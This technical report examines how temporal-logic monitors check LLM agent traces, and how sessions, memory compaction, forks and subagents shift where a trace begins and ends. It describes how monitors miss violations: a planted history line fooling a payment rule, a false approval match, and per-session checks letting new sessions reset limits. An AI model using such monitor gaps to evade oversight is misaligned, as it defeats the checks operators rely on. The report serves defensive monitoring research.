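# Where an agent's trace begins and ends: sessions, memory and subagents

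## What does a temporal rule assume about the run it judges?

A temporal rule is a requirement on the order in which things happen, such as "no refund without an earlier approval" or "every opened case is later closed". Customer-service policies contain many such rules, and now that language models act on company systems, researchers have built programs that automatically check the rules against a record of what the model did. The result applies only to that record, so somebody has to decide where the record begins, where it ends and whose actions belong in it.

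### Agents, events and traces

A large language model on its own only produces text. An agent is such a model run in a loop with a set of tools. The model writes a tool call, which names a tool and its arguments (for example, refund and 300 euros). A surrounding program executes the call on a real system and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) observe in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* that the model may reason at length between calls, but its reasoning affects the outside world only through the calls. Rules for agents therefore mostly govern tool calls.

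An event is one entry in the record of a run, usually a tool call and its result. The trace is the ordered, finite record of events against which one checks a rule. A session is a bounded stretch of work with its own temporary context, and an agent may later resume it. That context has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take in at one step. Persistent memory is anything the agent or its tools store after a session ends so that a later session can read it. An agent can start a subagent, a second agent that does part of the task and reports back to its parent. In a handoff, the first agent passes the rest of the task to a second agent, which continues it without reporting back.

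The final result of a run reveals little about the order of its steps. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026, preprint) tested seven models on multi-step procedures using simple arithmetic tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached the right answer in 94% of its runs but passed the check on the overall order of its calls only 15% of the time. Doing arithmetic steps out of order harms nobody, but policies on refunds and personal data often exist to enforce a particular order.

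Consider a support agent that handles one customer's case over two days.

| Session | Events, in order |
|---|---|
| Monday | open case; approve; refund 300 euros; withdraw consent |
| Tuesday | approve; refund 250 euros; read profile (by a subagent); close case |

"Withdraw consent" records that the customer no longer allows the company to use her profile. On Tuesday the agent starts a subagent to collect background on the case, and the subagent reads the profile. The company has four rules:

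- R1: each refund has an earlier approval that no other refund has already used.
- R2: refunds total at most 500 euros.
- R3: every opened case is later closed.
- R4: nobody reads the profile after the customer has withdrawn consent.

### Writing the rules in a logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a standard formal language for rules about order. Computer scientists first used it for concurrent programs. Its formulas describe runs that go on forever, so work on agents tends to use LTLf, a variant with the same syntax that evaluates formulas on finite traces. The usual reference for LTLf is De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013).

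The building blocks are plain statements about a single event, such as "refund" for "this event is a refund". One joins them with ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and → (if, then), and adds temporal operators. Number the events of the trace from 0 to last. At position i:

- X φ ("next") is true if i is not the last position and φ is true at i + 1.
- F φ ("eventually") is true if φ is true at i or at some later position, up to and including the last.
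- G φ ("always") is true if φ is true at i and at every later position up to the last.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ is true at some position j from i onwards and φ is true at every position from i up to, but not including, j.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0.

Three more operators refer to the past. Y φ ("previously") is true at position i if position i − 1 exists and φ is true there. O φ ("once") is true at i if φ is true at i or at some earlier position. φ S ψ ("since") is true at i if ψ is true at i or at some earlier position and φ is true at every position after that, up to and including i. The preprint *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes all three in its language for testing agents.

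Past operators are convenient because a policy usually attaches its condition to the action that is about to happen, but on finite traces they add no expressive power. LTLf with future operators alone can already express everything that first-order logic can express about a finite sequence, as De Giacomo and Vardi recall, and past operators translate directly into first-order logic.

R3 and R4 are easy to write down:

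R3: G(open → F close)

R4: G(withdraw → ¬F read), or equivalently G(read → ¬O withdraw)

Both shapes are familiar from business-process modelling. *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, 2014) lists them as "response" and "negation succession" among the patterns of Declare, a language for describing processes by constraints. If the customer could consent again after withdrawing, the rule could use "since" (S): G(read → ¬(¬consent S withdraw)) forbids reading after a withdrawal only until she gives new consent.

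The formula for R3 works when there is only one case. If two cases are open, closing either one after both have opened satisfies it. The rule then needs a variable, as in "for every case c, G(open(c) → F close(c))", which requires first-order temporal logic, the subject of *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022). As a practical shortcut, Elkoussy and Perez's checker substitutes each value that occurs in the trace into the formula and evaluates the results separately. A case number that never occurs in the trace is therefore never checked.

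R1 is harder than it looks. A stricter version fits into LTLf:

G(refund → Y(¬refund S approve))

The formula requires every refund to have an approval before it, with no other refund in between. This is the Declare pattern "alternate precedence", written backwards. It bars the agent from saving up approvals, so two approvals followed by two refunds violate the formula even though they satisfy R1.

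No LTLf formula captures R1 in full, because R1 requires counting without an upper limit and every LTLf formula corresponds to a checker with finitely many states. If a checker has k states, then among the k + 1 runs with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k approvals, two must leave it in the same state. One of these has m approvals and the other has n, with m smaller than n. If n refunds are then added to each, the checker must give both runs the same verdict, even though the run with n approvals satisfies R1 and the run with m approvals violates it.

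R2 caps total refunds at 500 euros, so a checker can track the total with a finite number of states. If refunds come in whole euros, it needs 502 states, one for each total from 0 to 500 and one for "exceeded". In cents it would need 50,002. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by keeping the running total in a counter outside the logic. The formula is then G(total ≤ 500), and at each event the checker receives only whether the comparison is true or false.

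### From formula to automaton

A program that checks an LTLf formula is usually a finite automaton. It has a fixed set of states, starts in one of them, updates its state after each event, and accepts the trace if it ends in an accepting state. Each state can be understood as what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy.

R3 starts as the requirement G(open → F close). An approval doesn't change it. An "open" event turns it into "F close, and G(open → F close)". A later "close" satisfies "F close", leaving the original requirement. Only these two requirements occur, however long the trace becomes, so two states are enough. R4 has three states. Events that aren't in the table don't change the state.

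| Rule | State | Move | Accepting at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3 | nothing owed (start) | open: to "closing owed" | yes |
| R3 | closing owed | close: to "nothing owed" | no |
| R4 | consent not withdrawn (start) | withdraw: to "withdrawn" | yes |
| R4 | withdrawn | read: to "failed" | yes |
| R4 | failed | none | no |

In R4's automaton, no transition leads out of "failed", so a breach is definite at the moment of the reading. In the other automaton, "closing owed" is a bad state only if the trace ends there. While the automaton is in that state, what a monitor (a program that follows the trace event by event) should report depends on whether more events can come.

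The general construction can require a lot of computation for larger formulas. De Giacomo and colleagues translate the formula first into a nondeterministic automaton, which may offer several moves for one event, and then into a deterministic one, which offers exactly one. Each step can enlarge the result exponentially. If a formula uses only past operators, one evaluates it at the last event and works back towards the first. According to a summary from Sapienza University of Rome, *Linear Time Logic in Finite Trances*, this yields an exponential improvement in computing the deterministic automaton. A monitor need not build the whole automaton in advance. Xiao and colleagues store only the remaining requirement and rewrite it at each event, and the computation this takes does not grow with the length of the trace.

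### Why there must be a first and a last event

All of this assumes that the trace has a first event. A formula is true of a trace if it is true at position 0, "once" and "since" reach back no further than position 0, and the automaton begins in its start state. For the four rules, the start state means that there is no unused approval, refunded money, open case or withdrawn consent. Whoever declares an event the first of a trace asserts that nothing before it matters to the rule, and the formula contains no test of that assertion.

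The last event matters as much. "Eventually" means eventually before the end, so moving the end can turn a satisfied rule into a violated one without any change in what the agent did. "Next" is easier to get wrong. At the last position X φ is false whatever φ is, since there is no next event. Suppose a company wants to forbid two refunds in immediate succession and writes G(refund → X ¬refund). A trace whose only refund is its last event violates this formula. Replacing X with "weak next", which is true at the last position by definition, fixes the problem. Experts have made this mistake too. De Giacomo and colleagues found that one Declare pattern, meant only to keep two tasks from following each other directly, also prevented the first task from ending the trace, which no informal description of the pattern had mentioned.

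Some formulas mean different things on endless and finite runs. On an endless run, GF backup requires backups to keep coming forever, but on a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi show, it is true exactly when the last event is a backup. Another rule might require that a conversation contain at least one question, that every question get a later reply and every reply a later question, and that no event be both. An endless conversation can satisfy this rule by alternating questions and replies, but a finite one can't, because its last question or reply has no question or reply after it. A rule written for a server that never stops may therefore mean something different when it is applied to an agent whose runs end.

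There is also more than one way to mark the end of a trace. A common method adds a special end event and repeats it forever, so that tools for endless runs can handle finite ones. De Giacomo and colleagues report that this preserves the meaning of all the standard Declare patterns but one, though not of LTLf formulas in general. Fu and colleagues use a similar encoding for the verification program nuXmv. They add one state before the first tool event, in which every statement about events is false, and an endlessly looping final state after the last event. Every event then has a successor, so a trace ending in a refund can pass G(refund → X ¬refund), which it would always fail in plain LTLf.

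### What current systems take one trace to be

Several recent systems apply rules of this kind to language-model agents, and each had to settle what a trace is.

In AgentLTL, a trace is the list of tool calls that the framework records from one execution of the agent's run function. Each entry holds the tool's name, arguments, result and position, counted from zero. A procedure is a set of weighted rules, and the compliance score is 1 minus the violated weight divided by the total weight. Elkoussy and Perez use the score to grade finished traces, to check each proposed call against the calls so far, and to reward a model during training. Rules that can't be settled until the run ends are checked then. Some of the built-in checks depend heavily on where counting starts. "Before(approve, refund)" compares only the first approval with the first refund, so it would miss a second, unapproved refund.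 Another check compares the nth occurrence of one tool with the nth occurrence of another, and one such check per refund would express R1 exactly. But whether Tuesday's approval is the first or the second depends on the trace boundary, which is the decision about which events come first and last and which runs to join.

Agent-C steps in earlier, while the model is still producing a tool call. In the preprint *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) express policies with predicates such as Before and After and translate them into first-order logic. When the model proposes a call, a solver tests whether the trace with that call added could still be continued to satisfy the policy. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. On 115 simulated retail tasks, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B kept to the policy in about 38% of cases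 without protection and in 100% with Agent-C. The share of tasks it completed within the policy rose from about 26% to 53%. This second gain is more informative, because the 100% follows largely from Agent-C letting through only calls that pass its own check.

An Agent-C run starts with the initial prompt and an empty trace. The trace closes with one of two end events, one for a run that may end without breaking the policy and one for a run that may not, for instance because a required call is still missing. A model output that contains text for the user and no tool call triggers the end event. This is an odd place to stop for a support agent, which has to write to the customer and then continue. Some of the retail tasks require the agent to get the user's confirmation before it acts. The formal transition rules of Kamath and colleagues contain no step that reopens a trace after such a reply.

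ContrAgent, a system by Xiao and colleagues, turns LTLf contracts into automata that either block calls during a run or grade a recorded run. The paper is a preprint, and two of its three authors are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose software the implementation is based on. In ContrAgent, each session has one trace and starts with an empty event history and counters at their initial values. When the session ends, the trace counts as complete and the verdicts become final. In Fu and colleagues' work, one trace covers one execution of a task.

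The systems differ even on what counts as one position in a trace. ContrAgent gives each agent action one position and attaches the tool's result to it. Fu and colleagues record a call and its return as two events, so the "next" event after a refund call may be just the refund's confirmation. A rule that uses "next" in one system therefore has to be rewritten for the other.

A trace could reasonably cover one execution of a run function, the stretch up to a final reply, a session or a task. These are nearly the same for an agent that starts, works alone and stops. The support agent, however, stopped on Monday with the case still open, resumed on Tuesday and had a subagent read the profile. Its eight events could form one trace, two traces of four, or three traces if the subagent's reading has its own record. R1 to R4 don't specify which of these the company meant.

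## Where do current agent systems start and stop recording a run?

The software that records an agent's run has usually set where the trace begins and ends before anyone writes a rule for the agent. A checker can read only the events that this software recorded, and can group them only by the identifiers the software attached.

### Six candidate units

One could cut an agent's activity into units of at least six kinds, listed here roughly from the smallest to the largest.

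| Unit | Opens with | Closes with | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model context | an empty context window | clearing or summarising the context | everything before the summary; subagents, which have their own contexts |
| Task | a request to the agent | the final answer, an error or a step limit | follow-up requests |
| Session | a new session identifier | the process stopping or the user leaving, until somebody resumes it | other sessions on the same matter |
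| Conversation thread | its first message | usually nothing | other threads with the same person; scheduled jobs |
| Agent identity | somebody creating the agent | somebody deleting it | other agents' work on the same case |
| User or case | first contact, or opening the case | closing the account or the case | events recorded without the user's or the case's number |

When a model's context gets too long, many systems compact it by replacing the older parts with a shorter summary while the session continues. A trace that covers one context contains only what the model could still see in full. That is a reasonable basis for checking whether the model ignored something it knew, but it can leave out earlier actions that still have effects, such as a refund the company has already paid.

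In AgentLTL and many benchmarks, a trace covers one task. This suits an agent that receives one instruction and carries it out. But if the customer writes back to ask for her shipping costs as well, a new task begins, and its trace doesn't include the refund she has already received.

A session is a technical unit, whereas a thread is what the customer regards as one conversation, such as an email exchange. A thread can span many sessions over weeks, and it usually ends when people stop writing.

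An agent identity is a configured agent with a name, instructions and tools. It serves many customers, so if R2 applied to everything one agent did, all those customers would share a single 500-euro limit. The company probably meant R1 to R4 to apply to a case. The case is also the hardest unit to record, because every program involved has to receive the case number and record it.

The units don't form a strict hierarchy. Compaction can spread one task over several contexts, several short tasks can share a context, and a case can pass between several agents.

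Researchers in process mining, which reconstructs business processes from the logs of company software, faced the same choice long before language-model agents existed. Their standard methods require every event to belong to exactly one case, so the analyst has to decide what counts as a case. In a web shop it could be an order, a delivery or a customer. If the case is the order, a delivery that combines three orders appears in the log three times. If it is the customer, two parallel orders merge into one sequence, and the payment for one can look like the payment for the other. Object-centric event logs let an event refer to several objects, so the analyst can choose later which to group by. For the support agent, this would mean storing the customer, the case, the session and the agent with every refund.

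### What tracing software records

Companies that run software on many machines already use tracing software to record a request's path from one machine to the next. The open-source project OpenTelemetry defines a common format for these records. Its basic record is the span, which covers one operation and holds a name, a start time, an end time and some identifiers. All spans with the same trace identifier form one OpenTelemetry trace. Every span except the first, called the root, also carries the identifier of its parent, the span it is part of. The root marks the beginning and end of the whole operation, according to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*.

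Before anyone can check a formula in the temporal logic LTLf against an OpenTelemetry trace, they have to choose whether to order its spans by start time or end time. OpenTelemetry's *Overview* describes a trace as a directed acyclic graph, a network of arrows without loops, in which the arrows connect parent and child spans. An LTLf formula needs a sequence, and spans can overlap. Suppose an approval runs from second 0 to second 5, and a refund from second 3 to second 4. R1 holds if a checker sorts the spans by start time, because the approval comes first, but fails if it sorts them by end time, because the refund comes first.

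An OpenTelemetry trace has no record that marks its end, because it consists of all the spans that carry its identifier. One span may record a job being added to a queue, and the span that records the job being processed may start long after the first has ended. A checker that treats the end of the root span as the end of the trace can therefore miss work that the same request started.

If the later work has its own trace, a span link can connect the two traces. OpenTelemetry recommends links for queued work with an unpredictable start time. The support agent's Tuesday session fits this description, so a link could run from Monday's last span to Tuesday's first span. But links are optional, so a missing link doesn't prove that two traces are unrelated.

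OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets the names of operations and their attributes for generative AI ("GenAI") agents. A create_agent span records the creation of an agent, an invoke_agent span records one invocation of it, and an execute_tool span records one tool call. A subagent would normally appear as an invoke_agent span below its parent's. Recent editions distinguish agents that run on a remote service from agents that run in the same process, and add an invoke_workflow span.

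These names cover some of the candidate units better than others. An invoke_agent span corresponds roughly to a task. The attribute gen_ai.agent.id identifies an agent, so one can collect everything that agent did, although the list of operations includes creating an agent but not deleting one. The attribute gen_ai.conversation.id identifies "a conversation (session, thread)", which treats two of the units as one. A system complies with the convention whether it issues a new identifier for each session or keeps the same one for a thread of many sessions. A checker that groups events by this attribute therefore has to determine which of these the system does.

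The identifier may also be missing, because agent spans must carry it only when it is available. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the recording software should fill it in when it is readily available, for example because the agent framework manages the conversation history or the model provider stores it. Developers who manage the history themselves may add the identifier but don't have to. The conventions for agent spans define no attribute for the customer or the case, but an operator can add one because spans accept arbitrary attributes.

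Recording of the chat history, which contains the tool calls with their arguments, is off by default because the history probably includes personal data. A checker for R2 needs the refund amounts, so the operator has to turn this recording on or log the amounts another way. Many installations also keep only a sample of their traces to save storage. If Monday and Tuesday have separate OpenTelemetry traces, software that samples by trace can keep Tuesday's and discard Monday's, and the remaining record then looks like a complete short run.

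The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists additions in each version from 1.37 to 1.41 and reports that the conventions still had the status "Development" in May 2026. Version 1.37, for example, renamed the model provider attribute. Existing software should keep emitting the old names unless the operator opts in to the new ones, so a case that stays open for months may have events under both names. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post on the vendor TrueFoundry's blog, says the conventions moved to their own repository in June 2026 and that the repository had no official release by 21 August. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the old page, confirms the move.

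In the meantime, projects invent their own identifiers. The AI component of Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, tags its spans with thread identifiers, one of which is shared by a parent agent and its subagents. In Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, a developer complains that every program that displays these records has to parse the tags and rebuild the grouping itself, and that no program read a newly added tag. The proposed fix is to map the tags to gen_ai.conversation.id.

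### What resuming, forking and ending do to the record

Agent toolkits also keep their own records, mainly so that an agent can resume its work later. Anthropic's Agent SDK is a library for building agents on top of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic defines a session in the SDK as the conversation history, which consists of the prompt, every tool call with its result, and every response. The SDK writes this history to disk while the agent works, so the saved record contains much of the information needed to check a temporal rule.

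A developer can reopen the most recent session in the current directory with "continue", or a specific session with "resume" and its identifier. Both add new events to the existing history. An application that serves several customers has to use identifiers, because "continue" could append one customer's request to another customer's record.

"Fork" creates a new session with its own identifier and a copy of the history so far, and leaves the original unchanged. Only the history is split. Anthropic warns that a forked agent's file edits are real and visible to every session in the same directory, and the same is true of refunds. Suppose a developer forks the support agent's session just after Monday's approval, and each copy then issues a refund. Each record contains one approval followed by one refund and satisfies R1, although the company has paid twice on a single approval. Even if the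 two records are joined, a checker that doesn't recognise the copied events counts the approval twice, so R1 still appears to hold.

According to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*, Claude Code restores the messages, tool calls and results when it resumes a session. If the session has been compacted, it loads the last summary and whatever that summary doesn't cover. The agent's context is then shorter than the session's history, so a checker should read the stored transcript rather than the agent's current context.

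Claude Code doesn't rerun a tool call that a crash interrupted. This is sensible, since repeating a refund would be worse than losing track of one. But the trace can then contain a refund call without a result, and only the payment system's records can show whether the money was sent. A subagent that was working in the background when the process ended appears as a note that it didn't finish.

A goal that the user has set carries over into a resumed session, but Anthropic notes that its turn count, timer and baseline for token usage are reset. Resuming can therefore set a counter back to zero even when someone relies on it to enforce a limit. In some cases the resumed session also starts in a different permission mode, the setting that determines what the agent may do without asking.

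None of this marks a session as permanently finished. Every query to the SDK ends with a result message, but the user can return to the session after exiting, as long as its file exists. By default, the file exists only on the machine that created it. To resume elsewhere, a developer can copy the file or mirror the transcripts to shared storage. Anthropic also suggests saving the needed results and putting them into the prompt of a new session, which it says is often more robust. This is good engineering advice, but it breaks the trace, because the new session has a new identifier and Monday's approval appears in it as a sentence in the prompt instead of an event.

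Subagents have separate transcripts. Anthropic describes a storage key containing the project, the session identifier and, for a subagent, an additional path such as subagents/agent-<id>. On Tuesday, the subagent's transcript would record that it read the customer's profile. A checker that opens only the main conversation would see that the parent started a subagent and received an answer, but would miss the read that R4 forbids. The shared session identifier lets the checker find both files, but the checker must still place the subagent's events correctly among the parent's.

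*Agent Team Work Zone* (Shouren Wang, 2026) describes these losses from a user's point of view. It is a single-author preprint that presents a tool for saving the state of Claude Code agents in files, and it includes no benchmarks or user studies. Its account of compaction agrees with Anthropic's page on managing sessions, but it goes further on agent teams, an experimental feature in which a lead agent coordinates several independent instances of Claude Code. Quoting Anthropic's documentation as of July 2026, Wang reports that resuming a session restores the lead and the team's task list but not the other members, and that the lead may try to message members that no longer exist. The task list can therefore still include tasks taken on by agents that no longer exist.

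According to Wang, an ordinary subagent can keep its history across a restart only if the user resumes the parent session. Wang also says that Claude Code deletes transcripts after thirty days by default. If a customer reopens a case after six weeks, the record of how it began may no longer exist.

According to Wang's reading of its documentation, OpenAI's coding agent Codex works in a similar way. The main agent starts subagents, collects their results and closes their threads when they finish. Each cloud task runs in its own environment and returns a proposed code change. Codex keeps an agent's definition from one session to the next, but not a running agent with its history.

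### What research data record

Commercial logs are rarely public, so researchers test monitors on the recorded runs that come with benchmarks. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, for a security workshop in November 2026) examines what such recordings are useful for, using three collections. AgentDojo tests whether instructions hidden in sources such as emails and web pages can hijack an agent. STAC contains 483 attacks built from tool calls that each look harmless, and R-Judge contains 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe.

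The rules are written in metric first-order temporal logic, which adds time limits to first-order temporal logic. Five general rules cover destructive actions, switching off protections, payments, sending data out, and operating devices or changing settings. Each is a weaker version of R1. It requires some earlier approval for an action of its kind, and one approval can cover any number of actions.

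MonPoly, an existing monitor for this logic, flagged 347 of the 483 attacks (71.8%) in the exported STAC log. According to the abstract, all three collections went through MonPoly, but the methods section describes this export only for STAC, and the AgentDojo figures appear to come from the team's own replay script. This probably matters little for rules this simple. On STAC, the team's own checker and three other monitoring programs agreed on the number of violations.

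All 483 attacks went into one log, so Kekatos and colleagues had to mark where one trace ended and another began. They labeled every event with its attack number. The rule uses this number as a variable, so an approval in one attack cannot authorize an action in another. In effect, the rule contains the linking key, the identifier that determines which events belong together.

In AgentDojo's recorded runs of GPT-4o without any defence, at least one rule fired in 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks. At least one rule also fired in 29.3% of the 123 runs without an attack (95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of the harmless runs. The team regards the rules as a way to select runs for human review, not as a way to block actions.

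These figures are weak evidence about temporal monitoring, because the recordings contain almost no approvals. There are none in the 6,899 AgentDojo runs, and the team found approval actions in only 6 of the STAC attacks and 2 of the R-Judge records. If a run contains no approval, the rule "no payment without an earlier approval" forbids the same actions as "no payment", and a list of forbidden words in tool names would give the same verdicts.

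In AgentDojo, the user can't approve anything the agent proposes because the test gives each run exactly one user message, at the start. The team ran the same count on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle retail and airline requests and must get the user's confirmation before changing anything. Its 1,980 recorded runs average about seven user messages each, and in 52.5% of them the user explicitly gives permission before the change. In STAC, the share with permission before the harmful step is 0.6%. So agent records can contain approvals, but as ordinary sentences. None of τ-bench's 26 tools is an approval tool, so a checker that reads only tool calls would find no approvals there either.

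Kekatos and colleagues found and corrected an error in how their checker detected approvals. They had searched tool names for approval words, including "ack" for "acknowledge". "Slack" also contains "ack", so each time an agent invited somebody to the chat program Slack, the checker recorded an approval and let every later action in that run pass. When a rule accepts any earlier approval, a single false one disables the rule until the trace ends, so a longer trace would let more actions pass unchecked.

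The rules became more useful when they relied on information that the recordings contain. One rule flagged only payments to recipients who had not appeared earlier in the account data. In the banking tasks, it flagged 24.0% of harmless runs, compared with 44.0% for the general payment rule, but it also detected fewer successful attacks (70.0%, down from 79.2%). An attacker can also write into the history, however. A single planted line that looked like account data made the monitor accept the attacker's account in 94% of the banking runs it had flagged. Trusting only answers to lookups that the agent had actually made closed this gap. A second proposed safeguard would trust only contacts known before the session began, but it could not be tested because none of the three collections contains session identifiers.

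None of them contains real timestamps either, only the order of the calls, so the team had to write its own logs to test rules with deadlines. In one log, MonPoly allows a data export 12 hours after the customer's consent and flags one 48 hours after it. This shows that the monitor applies the time limit correctly, but it doesn't measure how often real agents act on stale consent.

The proposed remedy is a record with twelve fields for every event:

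| Purpose | Fields |
|---|---|
| When and by whom | timestamp, actor, session_id |
| What happened | tool, action, object, recipient |
| What it relied on | source, approval_id, trust_domain |
| What changed | state_before, state_after |

According to Kekatos and colleagues, the software that runs the agent already has all of this information when it calls a tool, so recording it would add little overhead. They add that the fields alone are not enough, because a column for approvals stays empty if the user never gets a turn to approve anything.

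Until such data exist, nobody can use these three collections to measure how often a violation spans two sessions, or how many verdicts change when the same customer's sessions are joined. τ-bench has the conversations in which approvals occur, but no labelled attacks to compare a monitor's verdicts against.

The twelve fields would not determine where a trace begins and ends either. A session identifier groups the events within a session but does not show which sessions belong together. The actor field could show that a different agent read the customer's profile, but not which agent had started that one. A checker could connect the support agent's work on Monday and Tuesday only if somebody had put the case number in the object field, and even then it could not determine whether more events would follow.

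## What goes wrong when one run is cut into sessions?

The simplest way to check an agent that works in sessions is to check each session as a separate trace. The checker restarts for each session, and the run passes if every session passes. ContrAgent, the system by Xiao and colleagues, works this way. For some rules, this gives the same result as checking the whole run. For others, it misses breaches or reports breaches that never happened, and the rule determines which of these errors can occur.

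### The four rules on Monday, on Tuesday and on both days

| Rule | Monday alone | Tuesday alone | Both days joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: an unused approval for each refund | holds | holds | holds |
| R2: refunds of at most 500 euros | holds (300) | holds (250) | fails (550) |
| R3: every opened case is later closed | fails (case still open) | holds (no case opened) | holds |
| R4: no reading after withdrawal | holds (no reading) | holds (no withdrawal) | fails |

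Joining two traces means appending the second to the first and renumbering the events. The renumbering matters in AgentLTL because Elkoussy and Perez make each call's position part of its record. For example, Tuesday's approval is call 0 in Tuesday's trace but call 4 in the joined trace.

Checking each day separately gives the right result for R1 only because Monday's session didn't end between an approval and its refund. Suppose a manager had approved the second refund on Monday evening, so that the approval was Monday's last event and Tuesday began with the refund of 250 euros. The joined trace and Monday's trace would still satisfy R1, but Tuesday's would fail because its only refund has no approval before it. If the checker can block calls, it would block that refund, and the customer wouldn't get money the company had already agreed to pay.

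The error on R2 grows with the number of sessions. Each new session brings a new allowance of 500 euros, so ten sessions can pay out 5,000 euros on one case without failing a check. Anyone who can start a new session can get around the limit, even by accident.

### Missed violations and false alarms

Checking each session of a run separately can cause two kinds of error. It misses a violation when every session follows the rule on its own but the whole run breaks it. It raises a false alarm when the whole run follows the rule but at least one session, taken alone, breaks it. For a run cut into two sessions, the first error can't happen if joining two allowed traces always gives an allowed trace, and the second can't happen if every prefix and suffix of an allowed trace is also allowed.

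L is closed under joining if uv is in L whenever u and v are. If L has this property, checking two sessions separately misses no violation in the joined trace. Otherwise, some two sessions will each pass the check even though their joined trace is a violation. *Closures in Formal Languages* (2009) calls sets with this property "positive-closed" and notes that joining any fixed number of traces from such a set gives another trace in the set, so it is enough to consider two sessions at a time.

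L is closed under cutting if u and v are both in L whenever uv is. Since one can cut off the end of a trace and then its beginning, every unbroken stretch of an allowed trace must then be allowed too. *Quotient Complexity of Closed Languages* (Brzozowski, Jirásková and Zou, 2009) calls such a set factor-closed. It also defines two weaker properties that help to locate false alarms. A set is prefix-closed if every beginning of an allowed trace is allowed, and suffix-closed if every ending is. A session can fail because it stops too early if the set isn't prefix-closed, or because it starts too late if the set isn't suffix-closed.

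| Rule | Closed under joining | Prefix-closed | Suffix-closed | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | yes | yes | no | false alarm in a later session |
| R2 | no | yes | yes | missed violation |
| R3 | yes | no | yes | false alarm in an earlier session |
| R4 | no | yes | yes | missed violation |

Under R2 and R4, earlier events can only reduce what the agent may do later, so a checker without a record of them is too lenient. Under R1, an earlier approval adds to what the agent may do, so a checker without a record of it is too strict. R3 depends on a later event, which occurs after Monday's trace ends.

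A single rule can produce both errors. Suppose the company wants exactly one satisfaction survey per case. If the agent sends one on Monday and another on Tuesday, each session passes on its own but the whole run fails. If it sends one on Monday and none on Tuesday, Tuesday's session fails but the whole run passes.

False alarms can also lead operators to miss real violations. An operator who sees R3 fail every evening, for cases that the agent closes the next day, may start to ignore these failures. If the agent then never closes a case from Monday, the operator dismisses Monday's correct warning, and Tuesday's trace passes R3 because nobody opened a case on Tuesday. Many monitors avoid this by reporting such a rule as undecided.

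If the rule is given as an automaton, an algorithm can check for the properties in the table. *Decision Problems For Convex Languages* (2008) gives a test for closure under cutting whose running time grows at most with the square of the number of states. The test builds a second automaton that accepts exactly the allowed traces containing a forbidden stretch, then checks whether it accepts any trace.

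A similar search works for joining. It runs two copies of the automaton on the same events, one from the start state and the other from an accepting state that some first session can reach. A missed violation exists exactly when, for some such state, the same events can leave the first copy accepting and the second not accepting. For R4, the second copy can start in "withdrawn". A single "read" then leaves the first copy in its accepting start state and sends the second to "failed". This gives the shortest example of a missed violation: a session containing only "withdraw", followed by one containing only "read".

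### Rules that survive every cut

Some rules avoid both errors wherever the cut falls, but they are very simple. Suppose that for every trace and every way of cutting it into non-empty pieces u and v,

uv ∈ L exactly when u ∈ L and v ∈ L.

Then a trace is in L exactly when each of its events, taken alone as a trace of length one, is in L.

The proof is by induction on the length of the trace. For a single event there is nothing to prove. If we cut a longer trace a₁a₂…aₙ after a₁, then by assumption the whole trace is in L exactly when a₁ and a₂…aₙ are both in L. Since a₂…aₙ is shorter, the result already applies to it, so it is in L exactly when each of a₂ to aₙ is. The whole trace is therefore in L exactly when each of its events is.

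Conversely, if a rule only lists which events are permitted, a trace satisfies it exactly when both pieces do, wherever the trace is cut. In LTLf these rules have the form G b, where b describes one event and contains no temporal operator. Examples are "no single refund exceeds 400 euros" and "the agent never deletes an account". Checking session by session is therefore exact for all cuts only if the rule is about single events, and the order of events doesn't matter for such a rule.

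The same thing happens if we cut the support agent's run as finely as possible, with one event per session. A session containing only a refund always fails R1, so R1 becomes a ban on refunds. A session containing only the opening of a case fails R3, so R3 bans opening cases. R2 only limits each refund separately. R4 forbids nothing, because breaking it takes two events.

Brzozowski and colleagues published a close equivalent while studying how many states an automaton needs. L* is the set of all traces built by joining any number of traces from L, including none. They show that if L is factor-closed and every event of the alphabet occurs somewhere in L, then L* contains every possible trace. This is because each event is a stretch of an allowed trace and is therefore in L itself. If L is also closed under joining, L* adds at most the empty trace, so L already contains every non-empty trace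 made of events that occur in it, which is the single-event result. Their theorem concerns finite alphabets and rules that a finite automaton can check. The induction above needs neither condition, so it also covers R1 and refunds of arbitrary size.

If the verdict on a run is always the "and" of the verdicts on its sessions, wherever the run is cut, then the verdicts on single events determine all the others. This follows from a standard algebraic fact about sequences. *Groups, Graphs, Languages, Automata, Games and Second-order Monadic Logic* (2012) states that if each letter has a value from a system with an associative operation and a neutral element, there is exactly one way to extend the values to all sequences so that joining sequences combines their values. Here the letters are events, the values are "true" and "false", and the operation is "and".

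A guard that looks at each tool call in isolation can enforce only these single-event rules. Xiao and colleagues give four constructed traces in which every call is legitimate by itself but the order, history or number of calls breaks a rule. Such a guard catches none of the four violations, and ContrAgent catches all of them. If their four formulas were applied to each session separately, two could miss violations. These are "no changes to the file after the money-laundering check", which resembles R4, and "at most two transfers", which resembles R2. The other two require a policy check before any refund and a confirmation before any message goes out. Like R1, they would raise false alarms when the required step took place in an earlier session. A monitor that restarts with each session is still better than a guard without memory, but only within a single session.

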